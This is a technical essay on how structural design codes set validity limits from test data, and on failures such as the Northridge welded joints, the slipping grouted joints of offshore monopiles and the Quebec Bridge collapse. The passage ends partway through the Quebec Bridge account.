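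$$b = \frac{\sum r_e\, r_t}{\sum r_t^2}$$

A slope of 1.05 means that specimens are typically 5 percent stronger than the formula predicts.

Next the committee estimates the scatter around this line as a coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Steel strengths and dimensions also vary from building to building, usually by more than they do within one laboratory's specimens. Combining the two gives an overall variation *V*. With 100 tests or more, the design resistance is

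$$r_d = b\, r_t\, e^{-3.04Q - 0.5Q^2}, \qquad Q = \sqrt{\ln(1+V^2)}$$

where *r*<sub>t</sub> now uses average material properties. The 3.04 leaves about one chance in 850 that a part is weaker than its design resistance. Putting 1.64 in its place gives the characteristic resistance, which one part in twenty would fail to reach.

Suppose *b* is 1.05, the formula's scatter is 8 percent and the materials vary by 6 percent. *V* is then 10 percent, the characteristic resistance is 0.89 *r*<sub>t</sub> and the design resistance is 0.77 *r*<sub>t</sub>. The ratio between them, 1.15, is the safety factor designers see in the code. With only ten tests, Annex D replaces 3.04 with a larger number for the formula's scatter, and the design resistance falls to 0.70 *r*<sub>t</sub>. With four tests it falls to 0.45 *r*<sub>t</sub>.

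The calculation assumes that real structures resemble the specimens. Suppose a formula for beams leaves out the effect of depth. In tests, ninety shallow beams have an average resistance of 1.05 times the prediction, and ten beams a metre deep average 0.80 times. With 8 percent scatter in each group, the pooled tests give a characteristic resistance, which only one beam in twenty should fall below, of about 0.86 times the prediction. A typical deep beam would fall below it.

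When scatter is too large, Annex D allows the committee to add the missing variable to the formula, or to split the tests into subsets and analyse each separately. A stated limit is the crudest kind of split, because the committee keeps only the subset where the formula works.

### A table of tested dimensions

Some rules have limits that closely match the specimens tested. One example is the rules for steel moment frames, which resist earthquakes through stiff joints between beams and columns. In a strong earthquake the beams should yield (bend permanently) near their ends, because this absorbs energy without breaking the joint. Whether a joint survives depends on welds, bolts and small details whose effects are hard to calculate accurately. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake cracked many welded joints in and around Los Angeles, the American steel industry turned to full-scale testing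 to approve joint designs.

AISC's *Prequalified Connections for Special and Intermediate Steel Moment Frames for Seismic Applications* (2022), known as AISC 358, is the American Institute of Steel Construction's list of approved joints. It has twelve types. To qualify for "special" frames, the most demanding kind, a joint has to withstand repeated swaying to an angle of 0.04 radians. In a storey 4 m high, that moves the ceiling 16 cm sideways relative to the floor. The limits for five types in special frames are:

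| Joint | Deepest beam | Heaviest beam | Thickest flange | Smallest ratio of clear span to depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced beam section | 1,100 mm | 610 kg/m | 53 mm | 7 |
| Stiffened end plate, eight bolts | 910 mm | no limit | 25 mm | 7 |
| Bolted flange plate | 920 mm | 220 kg/m | 25 mm | 9 |
| Welded flange and web | 920 mm | 220 kg/m | 25 mm | 7 |
| Cast bolted bracket | 840 mm | 193 kg/m | 25 mm | 9 |

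The flanges are the wide plates at the top and bottom of a beam. In a reduced beam section, the fabricator trims them near the column so that the beam yields at the trimmed section, which protects the weld.

The limits in the table were set in different ways. For the welded joint, the depth and weight limits are those of the largest beam anyone had tested with it. That beam's flange was 24 mm thick, and AISC describes rounding the limit up to 25 mm as a small extrapolation. For the cast bracket, a beam weighing 313 kg/m met the requirement in testing, but then the bolts holding the bracket to the column broke suddenly. The review panel set the limit at 193 kg/m, although a beam of 223 kg/m had also passed.

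A short, deep beam has to strain more than a long one to reach the same sway, so the ratio of span to depth matters. Most tests of reduced beam sections had ratios of 8 to 10, but the panel allowed ratios down to 7, and down to 5 in less demanding frames, because most specimens had exceeded the requirement by a wide margin. For bolted flange plates, the panel set the minimum at 9, although specimens with ratios below 5 had succeeded.

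A joint's column limits often come from tests of a different joint. The panel had tests of flange-plate joints only on columns about 360 mm deep, but judged that these joints strain a column no more than others do. It therefore gave them limits comparable to those for reduced-beam-section joints, which had been tested on much deeper columns.

Design codes do not set a numerical limit for every condition. AISC leaves the acceptable slope of a beam to the engineer's judgment because its panel had no systematic tests of sloping beams. In one test programme, both specimens with beams sloped at 28 degrees fractured early. Shallow slopes probably do little harm, but no one has established the slope at which problems begin. A code that limits dimensions also needs a rule about weld metal. In the one reported failure among the welded-joint tests, the specimen's dimensions were all acceptable, but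 the fabricator had mistakenly used weld metal of low toughness, which caused the failure.

### A cap on one input

A code can also let designers use a material beyond its tests but give them no credit for the extra strength. ACI 318, the American Concrete Institute's building code, does this for shear, the sliding action that splits a beam along a diagonal crack near its supports. For decades the usual formula for the concrete's share of the resistance, in pounds and inches, was

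$$V_c = 2\sqrt{f_c'}\;b\,d$$

where *f*<sub>c</sub>′ is the concrete's compressive strength, *b* the beam's width and *d* its effective depth, from the compressed face to the steel bars. The square root may not exceed 100, which corresponds to a strength of 10,000 psi (69 MPa). The code's commentary explains that there were too few tests and too little experience above that strength. A designer may specify concrete of 15,000 psi, but has to calculate its shear strength as if it were 10,000 psi, which lowers the result by 18 percent. Beams with enough steel hoops are exempt.

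The cap also has a physical reason. Cracks in ordinary concrete run around the stones, leaving rough faces that grip each other. In very strong concrete, cracks run through the stones and leave smoother faces, so the square-root rule may overestimate strength.

A cap protects against only the variable it names. The old formula had no term for size and none for the amount of steel along the beam. As ACI shows in an answer to designers' questions, it overpredicted the strength of many specimens whose lengthwise steel was under 1 percent of the section. *Development of One-Way Shear Design Provisions of ACI 318-19 for Reinforced Concrete* describes the remedy, which draws on test databases that American and German committees built up over two decades. The old formula remains available for members with at least the minimum shear reinforcement. For others, such as many thick slabs, the 2019 edition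 uses

$$V_c = 8\,\lambda_s\,\rho^{1/3}\sqrt{f_c'}\;b\,d, \qquad \lambda_s = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+d/10}} \le 1$$

where ρ is the share of lengthwise steel. (This leaves out the terms for axial load and lightweight concrete.) The two formulas agree for a member up to 10 inches deep with about 1.6 percent of steel. For a slab 40 inches deep with 0.5 percent, the new formula gives 43 percent of the old value. Concrete strength had a limit all along, while the two variables behind this error had none.

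Codes also cap the strength of reinforcing bars. Moehle (2019) traces the American cap to decades-old research based on the assumption that most bars are Grade 60, which yield at 60,000 psi (414 MPa). Mills can now make bars almost twice as strong as those of a few decades ago, but the newer steel may stretch less before it breaks and gain less strength as it stretches. The old rules relied on both properties without listing them as inputs. The magazine Civil + Structural Engineer reports that the 2019 edition allows Grade 100 bars for bending and axial forces from gravity and wind. The limit is Grade 80 for concrete moment frames that must survive strong earthquakes.

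### A scope clause

The parametric curve in EN 1991-1-2, the Eurocode on fire loads, is a formula that gives the gas temperature in a room over time from the room's size, openings, wall materials and fuel. *Parametric fire curve for a fire compartment (2007)* applies it to a room with an opening factor, which measures how much air can enter, of 0.1024, inside the permitted range of 0.02 to 0.2. With that room's walls, the fire develops about 5.8 times faster than the reference fire behind the formula, and the code's formulas give a peak of about 1,050 °C after about 21 minutes.

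Infosteel's *Steel Buildings in Europe* lists a floor area up to 500 m², a height up to 4 m and no openings in the roof as the room limits within the curve's scope. It explains that these limits apply because the curve assumes one uniform temperature throughout the room. This assumption is reasonable after flashover, when everything in a room burns together. On a large open floor, a fire can burn through the fuel in one area and move to the next, so that some steel heats up while the rest is still cool.

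The assumption gradually becomes less accurate as floor area increases, and 500 m² is a convenient cutoff. SFPE, the Society of Fire Protection Engineers, gives the limit as 100 m² in its guide and notes that the Eurocode "does not provide any basis for these limits". The smaller figure probably comes from the trial version of the standard in the 1990s. If so, the permitted area grew fivefold between versions. Infosteel says some countries recommend the curve only for preliminary design, even within the limits, because it does not predict fire severity very accurately.

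The fire Eurocode has a new edition, and the British Standards Institution will withdraw the 2002 edition in the UK on 30 March 2028 (BSI, 2024). In a workshop presentation on the changes, Malakatas (2025) lists matters that the new text explicitly excludes, including the installation and maintenance of sprinklers, conditions on occupancy, and the upkeep of insulation. A design can depend on all of these, so the designer needs evidence for them from another source.

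Other limits apply to all the Eurocodes. According to UNI, the Italian standards body, the general rules assume competent builders, adequate supervision, proper maintenance and use as the designer intended. JRC's *Eurocode*, a page from the European Commission's research centre, says that dams and nuclear installations may need other provisions. A checking program could compare a floor area with 500 m², but it cannot check whether somebody will maintain the building for fifty years.

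### A lower factor outside the tested range

Manufacturers can bend thin sheet at room temperature into cold-formed steel members of almost any shape, so a committee can't test every shape. AISI (2024), the North American specification known as S100, handles this by changing the resistance factor, the number below 1 by which a designer multiplies the calculated strength.

A table in S100 lists the proportions and steel strengths for which the normal resistance factors apply, 0.85 for columns and 0.90 for beams. Outside these limits, a designer who has no tests may still calculate the strength by "rational engineering analysis", meaning appropriate theory, any available test data and sound judgment. The factor is then 0.80 for members and 0.55 for connections. This lowers the design strength of a column by about 6 percent and that of a beam by about 11 percent. Chen (2018) gives the same values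 for the 2016 edition.

The penalty is the same for a shape slightly outside the table and for one far outside it. A penalty of 6 or 11 percent seems ample for a shape slightly outside. No fixed percentage is reliable for a shape that fails in a way the theory leaves out, so safety then depends mostly on the designer's choice of theory.

If the AISI specification already covers the way a part would fail, a designer who uses rational analysis may not apply a higher resistance factor than the normal one. Without this limit, a designer could claim more strength for a connection by leaving the rules and using a factor of 0.55 instead of the normal 0.50.

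The penalty also works only if someone notices the limit. Dlubal, which makes a structural design program, explains in *AISI Table B4.1-1 Applicability Limits* (2023) that the program checks the table by default but lets the user switch the check off. A disabled check falls into the weakest class in Kaizer and colleagues' ranking for nuclear software.

### The lawful ways out

Testing is the most direct way to go beyond a code's limit. AISC's seismic code lets a project team use a joint that is not on the approved list if at least two full-scale cyclic tests support it. The test beam must generally have at least 90 percent of the depth of the real one and 75 percent of its weight per foot, so a successful test on a beam 36 inches deep weighing 150 pounds per foot can support the use of one 40 inches deep weighing 200 pounds per foot. Few of the heat-transfer formulas have a written rule for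 extrapolation like this.

S100 allows a higher resistance factor when a designer does more tests. A designer with no tests uses 0.80. If the tests match the calculation on average and scatter little, three tests of a beam or column support a factor of about 0.82, and ten support about 0.89. Three tests raise the factor only slightly, so a small project may reasonably skip them, while a manufacturer selling thousands of identical parts would probably do ten.

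Annex D of EN 1990 has a similar provision for a type of part whose formula and scatter are already well known. After one further test, a designer may take a share of the measured result as the characteristic resistance. If the scatter is 11 percent, the share is 69 percent. With two or three tests, each within 10 percent of their average, the share rises to 80 percent of that average.

Expert review is another way to go beyond a code's rules. AISC's review panel decides which joints to add to the list, and other engineers can then use them without repeating the tests. For a single unusual building, an independent group of engineers may examine the analysis. According to Civil + Structural Engineer, ACI 318 now has provisions for designing concrete buildings by simulating their response to recorded earthquakes, and these are meant to be used with a loading standard that requires independent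 peer review. Reviewers can consider combinations of conditions that no table anticipated, but the quality of their judgment depends on who they are and how much time they have.

Codes also leave room for special approval. AISI does not rule out other materials or designs of equivalent performance that the local building authority accepts. ACI 318 gives the sponsor of an unconventional system the right to present test data, analysis or a record of successful use to the building official. The 2002 edition of EN 1990 separates principles, which a designer must follow, from application rules, which a designer may replace with something at least as safe. A design with such a replacement can be lawful, but nobody may describe it as fully compliant with the Eurocode.

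These routes all shift the burden of proof to the designer. The committee has already shown that the rule is adequate within its limits, but a designer who goes outside them has to show adequacy to the authority, which may say no.

### How limits move

The maximum column depth permitted for reduced beam sections has roughly tripled in two decades. Guidance from 2000 allowed only columns about 310 and 360 mm deep. Caution was justified at the time, because deeper columns twisted in tests. Two of three deep-column specimens reached the required sway but lost considerable strength, and the third fell just short when its column fractured.

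An analysis in 2002 suggested that the laboratory had held the specimens in a way that no real building would. Large tests in 2004 showed that columns up to 920 mm performed well with a concrete floor slab or proper bracing. After further testing, AISC raised the column limit to about 1,000 mm in the 2022 edition. The same edition raised the beam limits from 920 to 1,100 mm deep and from 450 to 610 kg/m. Beams within the old limits may omit the extra bracing near the trimmed flanges if they support a concrete slab with closely spaced connectors, but larger beams may not.

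A better detail can widen the range of designs a code allows. In an end-plate joint, the fabricator welds a plate to the end of the beam and the builder bolts it to the column. The four-bolt versions are limited to beams up to 600 mm deep, but successful tests extended the range of the stiffened eight-bolt version to 36 inches (910 mm). In a test with a concrete slab touching the column, the lower bolts broke early because the slab had changed how the joint shared the load. The researchers repeated the test with flexible material between the slab and the end plate, and the joint performed acceptably. AISC now allows slabs separated in this way if the beam is at least 600 mm deep and there are no connectors near the column.

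Cold-formed steel has a similar history. AISI's *Supplement No. 2 to the North American Cold-Formed Steel Specification, 2007 Edition* (2010) expanded the range of shapes and materials eligible for the normal resistance factors. Design and Build with Metal's *Resistance factors for cold-formed steel compression members covered in new AISI report* (2018) reports that researchers at Virginia Tech later re-examined 675 column tests and found that the newer Direct Strength Method predicted strength well enough to justify higher resistance factors.

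Limits can also tighten. The 2000 guidance accepted reduced beam sections with either bolted or welded beam webs (the web is the upright plate between the flanges). In later tests of nearly identical specimens, those with welded webs reached the required sway and those with bolted webs did not, so AISC now requires a welded web in special frames. In thin sheet steel, researchers found that one formula could overpredict strength when a bend's radius was more than ten times the sheet's thickness. Chen reports that the committee limited the formula to bends up to that ratio and referred designers to other methods for larger radii.

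### Piles for offshore wind turbines

Most offshore wind turbines stand on a monopile, a single steel tube driven into the seabed. Wind and waves push the turbine sideways, so the designer must know how strongly the soil resists. For decades the offshore industry used p–y curves, which treat the soil as a row of independent springs along the pile. Each curve gives the soil's sideways force *p* for a sideways movement *y*.

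The curves came largely from tests in the 1950s to 1970s on piles for oil platforms. Tests in sand at Mustang Island, Texas, used a steel tube 0.61 m wide and 21 m long, about 34 times as long as it was wide. Monopiles are typically 5 to 10 m wide and only about 3 to 6 times as long. A slender pile bends near the top while its lower end hardly moves, but a monopile is so stiff that it rotates almost as one piece, and its base moves in the opposite direction to its top.

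When a wide pile tilts, soil drags upwards on one side and downwards on the other, which resists the tilt. The base also resists sliding and turning. These forces have little effect on a slender pile, and a model that treats the soil as a row of sideways springs leaves them out. Limits stated only in terms of soil type and load would not have revealed this change, which comes from the pile's geometry. The classification society DNV GL eventually warned that the curves used for the springs came from slender piles up to about a metre wide and were not generally valid for larger monopiles.

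A group of wind developers and universities, including Oxford, Imperial College London and University College Dublin, set up the PISA (Pile Soil Analysis) project to replace the method. In 2014 and 2015 they pushed piles sideways in stiff clay at Cowden in England and in dense sand at Dunkirk in France. The piles were up to 2 m wide and 3 to 10 times as long as they were wide. The researchers used the results to check detailed three-dimensional computer models, ran those models for full-size monopiles, and fitted a simpler design method to the output. The simpler method keeps the sideways springs and adds resistance to tilting along the pile's sides and to sliding and turning at its base.

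The old rule was mostly conservative. For short, wide piles it generally predicted too little stiffness and strength, so designers made monopiles longer and heavier than necessary. Underestimating stiffness can still cause problems, because designers have to keep a turbine's natural frequency away from the frequency at which its blades pass the tower. Many early turbines had higher natural frequencies than their designers had calculated. A stiffer foundation usually moves the natural frequency further from that of the waves, but in some designs it also moves it closer to that of the passing blades.

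Before the field tests, nobody could have been confident that the old curves erred on the safe side. Some earlier computer studies of large piles in sand had suggested that the curves were too stiff deep in the ground, which would have made them non-conservative. The new method also has limits. Its developers fitted it to simulations of piles 5 to 10 m wide and 2 to 6 times as long, but the widest pile they pushed in a field was 2 m. For wider piles the method relies on the computer model, and manufacturers already make monopiles wider than 10 m, which is outside the simulated range.

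### Do tight limits keep out good designs?

The monopiles show the drawback of a rule that is untested in the relevant range. Designs can be safe but use far more steel than they need, and a strict code might have barred them altogether. A limit drawn tightly around the tests excludes untested designs along with those that have failed. AISC restricts reduced beam sections to joints on the column's flange, although the few tests on the column's weaker side gave acceptable results. Its commentary on end plates reports no evidence that modest departures from the tabled dimensions would make a significant difference, but a joint slightly outside the table still loses its approval.

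Researchers have successfully tested reduced beam sections with straight, tapered and curved cuts, but AISC approved only the curved cut because most of the tests used it. Financial interest can also affect what gets tested. The company that held the patent on the cast bracket had a reason to help establish it through testing. No company has the same reason to test a plain detail that anyone may copy, so such a detail could stay off AISC's list indefinitely even if it is just as strong.

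Tighter rules also penalize products that have worked for years. Informed Infrastructure's *Code Update* reports that the lower shear strengths in ACI 318-19 have particularly hurt makers of precast concrete, whose walls, vaults and slabs often have no shear reinforcement. A manufacturer with thousands of sound vaults in the ground has reason to question the new formula, but many of those vaults may never have carried their full design load, in which case their survival is weak evidence of their strength.

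A designer can go outside a code's limits by testing, analysing or applying for approval, but on small projects the limits often amount to a ban. Full-scale tests of a beam joint take a large laboratory, months of work and specimens that nobody can use afterwards. The developer of a skyscraper may pay for that, but the owner of a three-storey office will choose a joint from the code's list.

Some joints failed when researchers tested beyond the limits. Deep columns twisted, sloping beams fractured, a slab broke the bolts of an end plate, and bolted webs performed worse than welded ones. Other extensions went well, such as the larger beams approved in 2022. Researchers tend to test where they expect trouble, so the share of failures among these cases overstates the risk of a typical extension. But engineers had expected several of the failed joints to work, and a rule that accepted any plausible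 design would have allowed them in buildings.

The better argument therefore favours limits, provided that the committee records the reason for each one. A designer with a 26 mm flange can learn from AISC's commentary that the 25 mm limit for a welded joint is the largest tested size, rounded up, and so has a reasonable case to take to a reviewer. A designer whose bolted bracket is too heavy can learn that bolts broke at a higher weight, and should look for another joint. A designer with a 600 m² fire compartment cannot tell from the Eurocode's limit or its history which of these positions applies.

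## Which structures failed after a design rule was applied beyond its tests?

A code committee can set a size limit only if someone has noticed that size matters. In the failures below, designers mostly followed the accepted rule, but their structures were much larger than the test specimens it was based on, and their calculations did not reveal the problem.

### Welded steel frames in the Northridge earthquake

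From the 1970s, engineers in California usually joined the beams and columns of steel moment frames by welding the beam's flanges directly to the column and bolting its web. They relied on the welds to hold while the beams yielded. *Weldment Component Test for Steel Moment Connections* (Jones and Ingraffea, 2004) reports that welds fractured in over 100 buildings with these frames when the Northridge earthquake shook Los Angeles on 17 January 1994. None of the buildings collapsed, and inspectors often found the cracks only after stripping off the fireproofing. *Economical Welding Details and Design for Continuity and Doubler Plates* (Uang and Reynolds, 2020) notes that the damage occurred at much less sway than engineers had assumed the frames could take.

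Much of the evidence for the joint came from Egor Popov's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, around 1970. The first beams tested were only 8 inches (200 mm) deep. Later ones were 18 and 24 inches (460 and 610 mm) deep and weighed up to 113 kg/m. By the 1980s, designers were using beams 30 to 36 inches (760 to 910 mm) deep, often weighing more than 200 kg/m. Jones and Ingraffea attribute the change to cost. Older buildings had many moment frames with moderately sized members, while newer ones relied on a few frames with large members. Very few tests supported the change.

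The early results also looked better than they should have. Popov's group judged the joint satisfactory after disregarding specimens that had performed poorly, reportedly because their welds were poor. Welders on building sites also make poor welds, so the discarded specimens were relevant.

Laboratories judge such a joint by its plastic rotation, the permanent part of the angle through which it bends before it breaks. Engineers then regarded 0.015 radians as adequate. After the earthquake, Charles Roeder reviewed the tests for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in a *State of the Art Report on Connection Performance* (2000), known as FEMA 355D. For the old type of joint, the average plastic rotation fell with the beam's depth *d* in inches:

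$$\theta_p = 0.051 - 0.0013\,d$$

| Beam depth | Average plastic rotation (radians) |
|---|---|
| 18 inches (460 mm) | 0.028 |
| 24 inches (610 mm) | 0.020 |
| 30 inches (760 mm) | 0.012 |
| 36 inches (910 mm) | 0.004 |

By this line, the joint is adequate on average for beams up to about 28 inches deep, slightly deeper than the deepest Berkeley beam. The line needs its own validity range because it gives a negative rotation for a 40-inch beam. The tests came from different decades, so changes in steel and welding may explain part of the apparent effect of depth.

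Geometry explains some of the fall. If a beam of depth *d* yields over a length ℓ near the column, a plastic rotation θ stretches its flange by a strain of roughly

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{\theta\,d}{2\ell}$$

The yielding length depends mainly on the span. If a designer replaces a 24-inch beam with a 36-inch one over the same span, the flange and its weld have to stretch about 50 percent more for the same rotation.

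The weld metal mattered at least as much. Welders laid it against a steel strip called a backing bar and usually left the bar in place. The bar's unfused edge acted as a crack along the root of the weld. Jones and Ingraffea cite analyses of fractured welds from buildings and laboratories that traced most fractures to this edge and found the weld metal not tough enough. According to the SAC Steel Project's *Database Notes*, most joints of the period had no requirement for notch toughness, which is resistance to fracture from a sharp flaw.

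The formula for stress intensity in fatigue also gives the stress at which a crack suddenly runs:

$$\sigma = \frac{K_c}{Y\sqrt{\pi a}}$$

*K*<sub>c</sub> is the toughness, *a* is the depth of the flaw and *Y* is about 1.12 for a crack at an edge. If the weld metal has a toughness of 60 MPa√m and the flaw at the backing bar is 10 mm deep, the weld breaks at about 300 MPa, before a beam with a yield strength of 345 MPa begins to bend permanently. With a 3 mm flaw, the same weld would hold until about 550 MPa, and the beam would yield first. An ordinary strength calculation includes neither the toughness nor the flaw depth, and assumes that the weld is as strong as the steel around it.

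Stronger steel made the problem worse. Designers commonly specified beams with a minimum yield strength of 248 MPa, but by the 1990s mills were often supplying steel that yielded at around 340 MPa. A beam made of the stronger steel pulls on its welds about 37 percent harder before it yields. The bottom flange weld was also awkward to make, because the beam's web interrupted each pass.

Shortly before the earthquake, Michael Engelhardt and Abdul Husain tested eight of the standard joints in Texas, using beams 18 to 24 inches deep. These were no deeper than the Berkeley beams, yet the welds fractured and only one specimen reached 0.015 radians, so size was not the only cause. Jones and Ingraffea say these experiments predicted the Northridge failures.

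Much later, Uang and Reynolds tested four joints whose full-width flanges were welded to the column with tough weld metal. The 36-inch beam completed the required cycle at a sway of 0.04 radians, then fractured in the next one. That sway corresponds to a plastic rotation of roughly 0.03, about seven times the average that Roeder's line gives for that depth. The 33-inch and 30-inch beams lasted until the cycles at 0.06, and the 24-inch beam until 0.05. Deep beams can perform well if the welds are good. These tests show no clear trend with depth, though there were only four.

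Before 1994, the building code used in California had no limit on beam size for this joint. The 1988 edition described the welded flanges and bolted web and let engineers treat the joint as adequate without testing it. The tested sizes were in published reports, but a designer following the code had no reason to look for them.

Later in 1994 the code's publishers withdrew this blanket approval. FEMA funded a large research programme by the SAC Joint Venture, a partnership of Californian engineering organisations, which led to the requirement for full-scale tests and to limits such as those in AISC 358. Uang and Reynolds consider the rule that ties designs to tested dimensions the most important of the new rules. The SAC Steel Project set up a database with up to 65 entries for each test, including the type of weld, what the welder did with the backing bar, and the measured strength of the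 steel, so that later engineers can see more than whether the test passed.

Jones and Ingraffea proposed cutting the cost of full-scale tests by testing only the region around a single weld. Seven of their specimens would need about as much steel as one full joint. The weld stays at full size because the flaws that start a fracture do not shrink with the model, so a scale model can be used to study buckling but not fracture.

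### Grouted joints under offshore wind turbines

Monopiles under offshore turbines had a similar problem in the opposite direction, because a feature of the steel's surface did not grow with the pile. On many early monopiles, a wider steel tube, the transition piece, fitted over the top of the pile. Installers levelled it with jacks, filled the gap between the tubes with high-strength grout, and removed the jacks once the grout had hardened. This left a few centimetres of clearance above the temporary brackets, so only the bond and friction between the grout and the smooth steel held up the turbine.

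In 2009, operators found that transition pieces had slipped down, in some cases onto the brackets. *Wear in Large Diameter Grouted Connections for Offshore Wind Energy Converters* (Dallyn, El-Hamalawi and colleagues, 2012) traces the first rumours to Egmond aan Zee, a Dutch wind farm. In September 2009 DNV (later DNV GL) warned operators that such joints might not be strong enough to carry vertical load. Over 650 monopiles, around 60 percent of Europe's offshore wind foundations, had joints of this design. All were at risk, though not all had slipped. Some later accounts say about 700 slipped, but that would be nearly every one, so the figure is probably the number at risk. The main danger was fatigue rather than sudden collapse, because the brackets were not meant to carry the turbine and their welds could crack within the 20-year design life.

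The design had come from oil and gas platforms, where grouted joints between piles and steel legs had worked for decades. According to Dallyn and colleagues, the equations for vertical capacity in DNV's wind standard and in ISO 19902, the international standard for steel platforms, rested on two sets of experiments from the 1980s. The wind industry's joints were outside the range of those tests in several ways:

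| | Tests behind the equations | Monopile joints |
|---|---|---|
| Grout strength | up to 80 MPa | about 120 MPa |
| Pile diameter relative to wall thickness | up to 30 | around 40 |
| Thickness of grout | up to 40 mm | up to 100 mm |

The loads also differed. Dallyn, El-Hamalawi and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental investigation on the development of wear in grouted connections*, estimate that the ratio of bending moment to vertical load is about eight times higher in a wind turbine's joint than in a typical oil and gas joint. The tubes generally overlap by about 1.5 pile diameters in wind turbines, compared with up to six on platforms. The paper gives diameter-to-thickness ratios of more than 85 for wind and typically 45 for oil and gas. The wind figure is about twice the one in the table, perhaps because the earlier paper used the radius.

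One of the original studies, *Grouted Pile-to-Sleeve Connection Tests* (Lamport, Jirsa and Yura, 1986), carried out eighteen tests and found that a bending moment did not reduce the joint's strength. It also found that the joint's strength rose with the square root of the grout's strength. If that rule is extended from 80 to 120 MPa grout, it predicts a joint 22 percent stronger. But once the initial bond breaks, friction and the roughness of the steel matter more than the strength of the grout.

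A simplified calculation shows why diameter matters. Before the outer tube can slide, small bumps on the steel have to ride up over the grout. This forces the two tubes apart by about the height of a bump, δ, and the tubes squeeze back. For thin tubes of radius *R* and wall thicknesses *t*₁ and *t*₂, the shear stress that resists sliding is roughly

$$\tau \approx \frac{\mu\,E\,(\delta/R)}{R/t_1 + R/t_2}$$

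where μ is the coefficient of friction and *E* the stiffness of steel. Designers had assumed that the bumps grew in proportion to the pile's diameter. In that case δ/*R* is the same at every size, and a joint of given proportions is equally strong per square metre whether it is one metre wide or five. But manufacturers roll and finish the steel in the same way for piles of any diameter, so the bumps stay about the same height and the resistance falls as the pile gets wider.

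A pile 1 m wide with bumps 0.2 mm high has a resistance of about 0.42 MPa if *R*/*t* is 40 for both tubes and μ is 0.4. The old assumption gives the same value for a monopile 4.2 m wide, but if the bumps are still 0.2 mm high, the resistance is only 0.10 MPa. A joint 6.3 m long needs about 0.05 MPa to hold up a turbine, tower and transition piece weighing 450 tonnes, so the margin is about two instead of about eight. Water reduces the margin further, since friction in the 2016 experiments was about a quarter lower in wet samples than in dry ones.

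When the wind bends the tower, the steel slides against the grout. Friction opposes that movement, which can leave little of it to support the weight, so the transition piece can creep downwards each time the load reverses. This fits what operators observed. The slipping began with the first large overturning load after the turbine went into operation, and monitors later recorded movements of more than 1 mm as the wind changed or the turbine started and stopped.

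DNV and its industry partners investigated grouted monopile joints between late 2009 and early 2011. *Behaviour of grouted connections of monopile structures* reports that capacity fell more with diameter, and was more sensitive to surface tolerances, than the standards predicted. A statement about the project in PES's *New design practices for offshore wind turbine structures* adds that sliding wore the grout away. The project advised against plain cylindrical joints unless something else carried the vertical load.

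The oil and gas rules did state limits, but mostly on ratios and grout strengths. Limits on ratios cover every size only if the rule includes all the ratios that matter, and the rule omitted δ/*R* because it treated that ratio as constant. ISO 19902 also omitted bending from its check of these joints, according to the University of Strathclyde's *Review of standards* (2014).

The effect of large diameters had been in print for more than thirty years. *Fatigue of Grouted Connections* (Lotsberg, 2016) describes a 1977 document in which the UK Department of Energy noted that the American rules rested on tests of small, stiff piles, and that recent tests had shown a severe loss of strength in large piles like those in the North Sea. The Department recommended shear keys (rings of weld bead on both steel surfaces that lock the grout in place), full-scale or accurately scaled tests, and a safety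 factor of at least 6. The standards that wind designers followed had not turned this warning into a limit. They did draw on some newer tests, but these applied either vertical load or bending, whereas a turbine applies both together.

The findings led to the withdrawal of the most widely used design code for these joints, according to *Design of Grouted Connections in Offshore Wind Turbines*. DNV's project developed a slightly conical joint for new turbines. If the bond breaks, the transition piece settles a little and wedges against the grout.

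Shear keys were the obvious alternative, but PES reports that the project would not recommend them yet because the existing rules for them rested on limited tests with alternating loads. A second project tested them in fatigue in 2011 and 2012. *Capacity of cylindrical shaped grouted connections with shear keys in offshore structures* describes the specimens, which were boxes because a full-size tube would have needed a very large test rig. The boxes had full-thickness grout and were about as stiff as the walls of a large pile, so they reproduced the conditions the older tests had missed.

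For turbines already at sea, engineers mostly added brackets with rubber bearings to carry the weight. The grout still has to carry the bending, so its wear matters. In the 2016 experiments, the most worn wet sample lost 1.2 mm of thickness over about 400 m of sliding. Dallyn and colleagues had earlier used monitoring data to estimate about 73 km of sliding over a turbine's life. At the same wear rate, the grout would lose about 220 mm over that distance, more than twice its thickness. That can't be a literal forecast, but the tests covered far less sliding than the repaired joints have to withstand.

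The oil industry has since begun applying this lesson to its own platforms. *Assessment of Capacity of Grouted Connections in Piled Jacket Structures* reports that bending, which designers neglected until recently, can cause more than twice as much stress in a platform's piles as the vertical load. A DNV (2024) presentation describes a project to write guidance for reassessing older platforms that do not meet the 2022 Norwegian rules.

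### Sibly and Walker's pattern

The monopile joints closely fit a pattern that Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker had described three decades earlier in *Structural Accidents and their Causes* (1977). They studied bridge failures and argued that each had a similar history. Engineers made a successful type of bridge gradually longer or more slender, until an effect that had been too small to matter in the early examples destroyed a later one. The designers had provided the strength that the accepted method required, but the method left out that effect.

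| Year | Bridge | Type | Effect that had seemed minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Chester | Cast-iron girders strengthened with iron ties | Sideways instability of the girder |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Iron trusses on tall piers | Wind pressure |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Steel cantilever | Buckling of built-up compression members |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, Washington | Suspension bridge | Oscillation in wind |

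Some of these failures are stronger examples than others of a rule applied beyond its tests. Later investigators have argued that fatigue from a sharp corner in the casting broke the Dee girder. At the Tay, faulty ironwork and poor maintenance contributed to the collapse, and the bridge was not much more slender than its predecessors. Tacoma Narrows is a strong example because its deck was far more flexible than those of earlier long suspension bridges. Quebec is also a strong example, and its mechanics are simple enough to work through.

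### The Quebec Bridge

The Quebec Bridge was to cross the St Lawrence River with a main span of 549 m, longer than the 521 m spans of Scotland's Forth Bridge, which were then the longest in the world. The first plan had a span of 488 m, but Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, lengthened it in 1900, partly to keep the piers out of deep water. The new span was 12.5 percent longer, which increased the bending from a given weight per metre by 27 percent, because bending rises with the square of the span. Resisting the extra bending takes more steel, which adds weight.

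The designers didn't revise their estimate of the bridge's weight when the span changed. By the time they discovered the error, the builders had already made and erected much of the steel. Cooper calculated that stresses would be about 7 to 10 percent higher than planned and accepted the increase. On 29 August 1907, with the southern half partly built, two compression members near the pier gave way and the steelwork fell, killing 75 workers.

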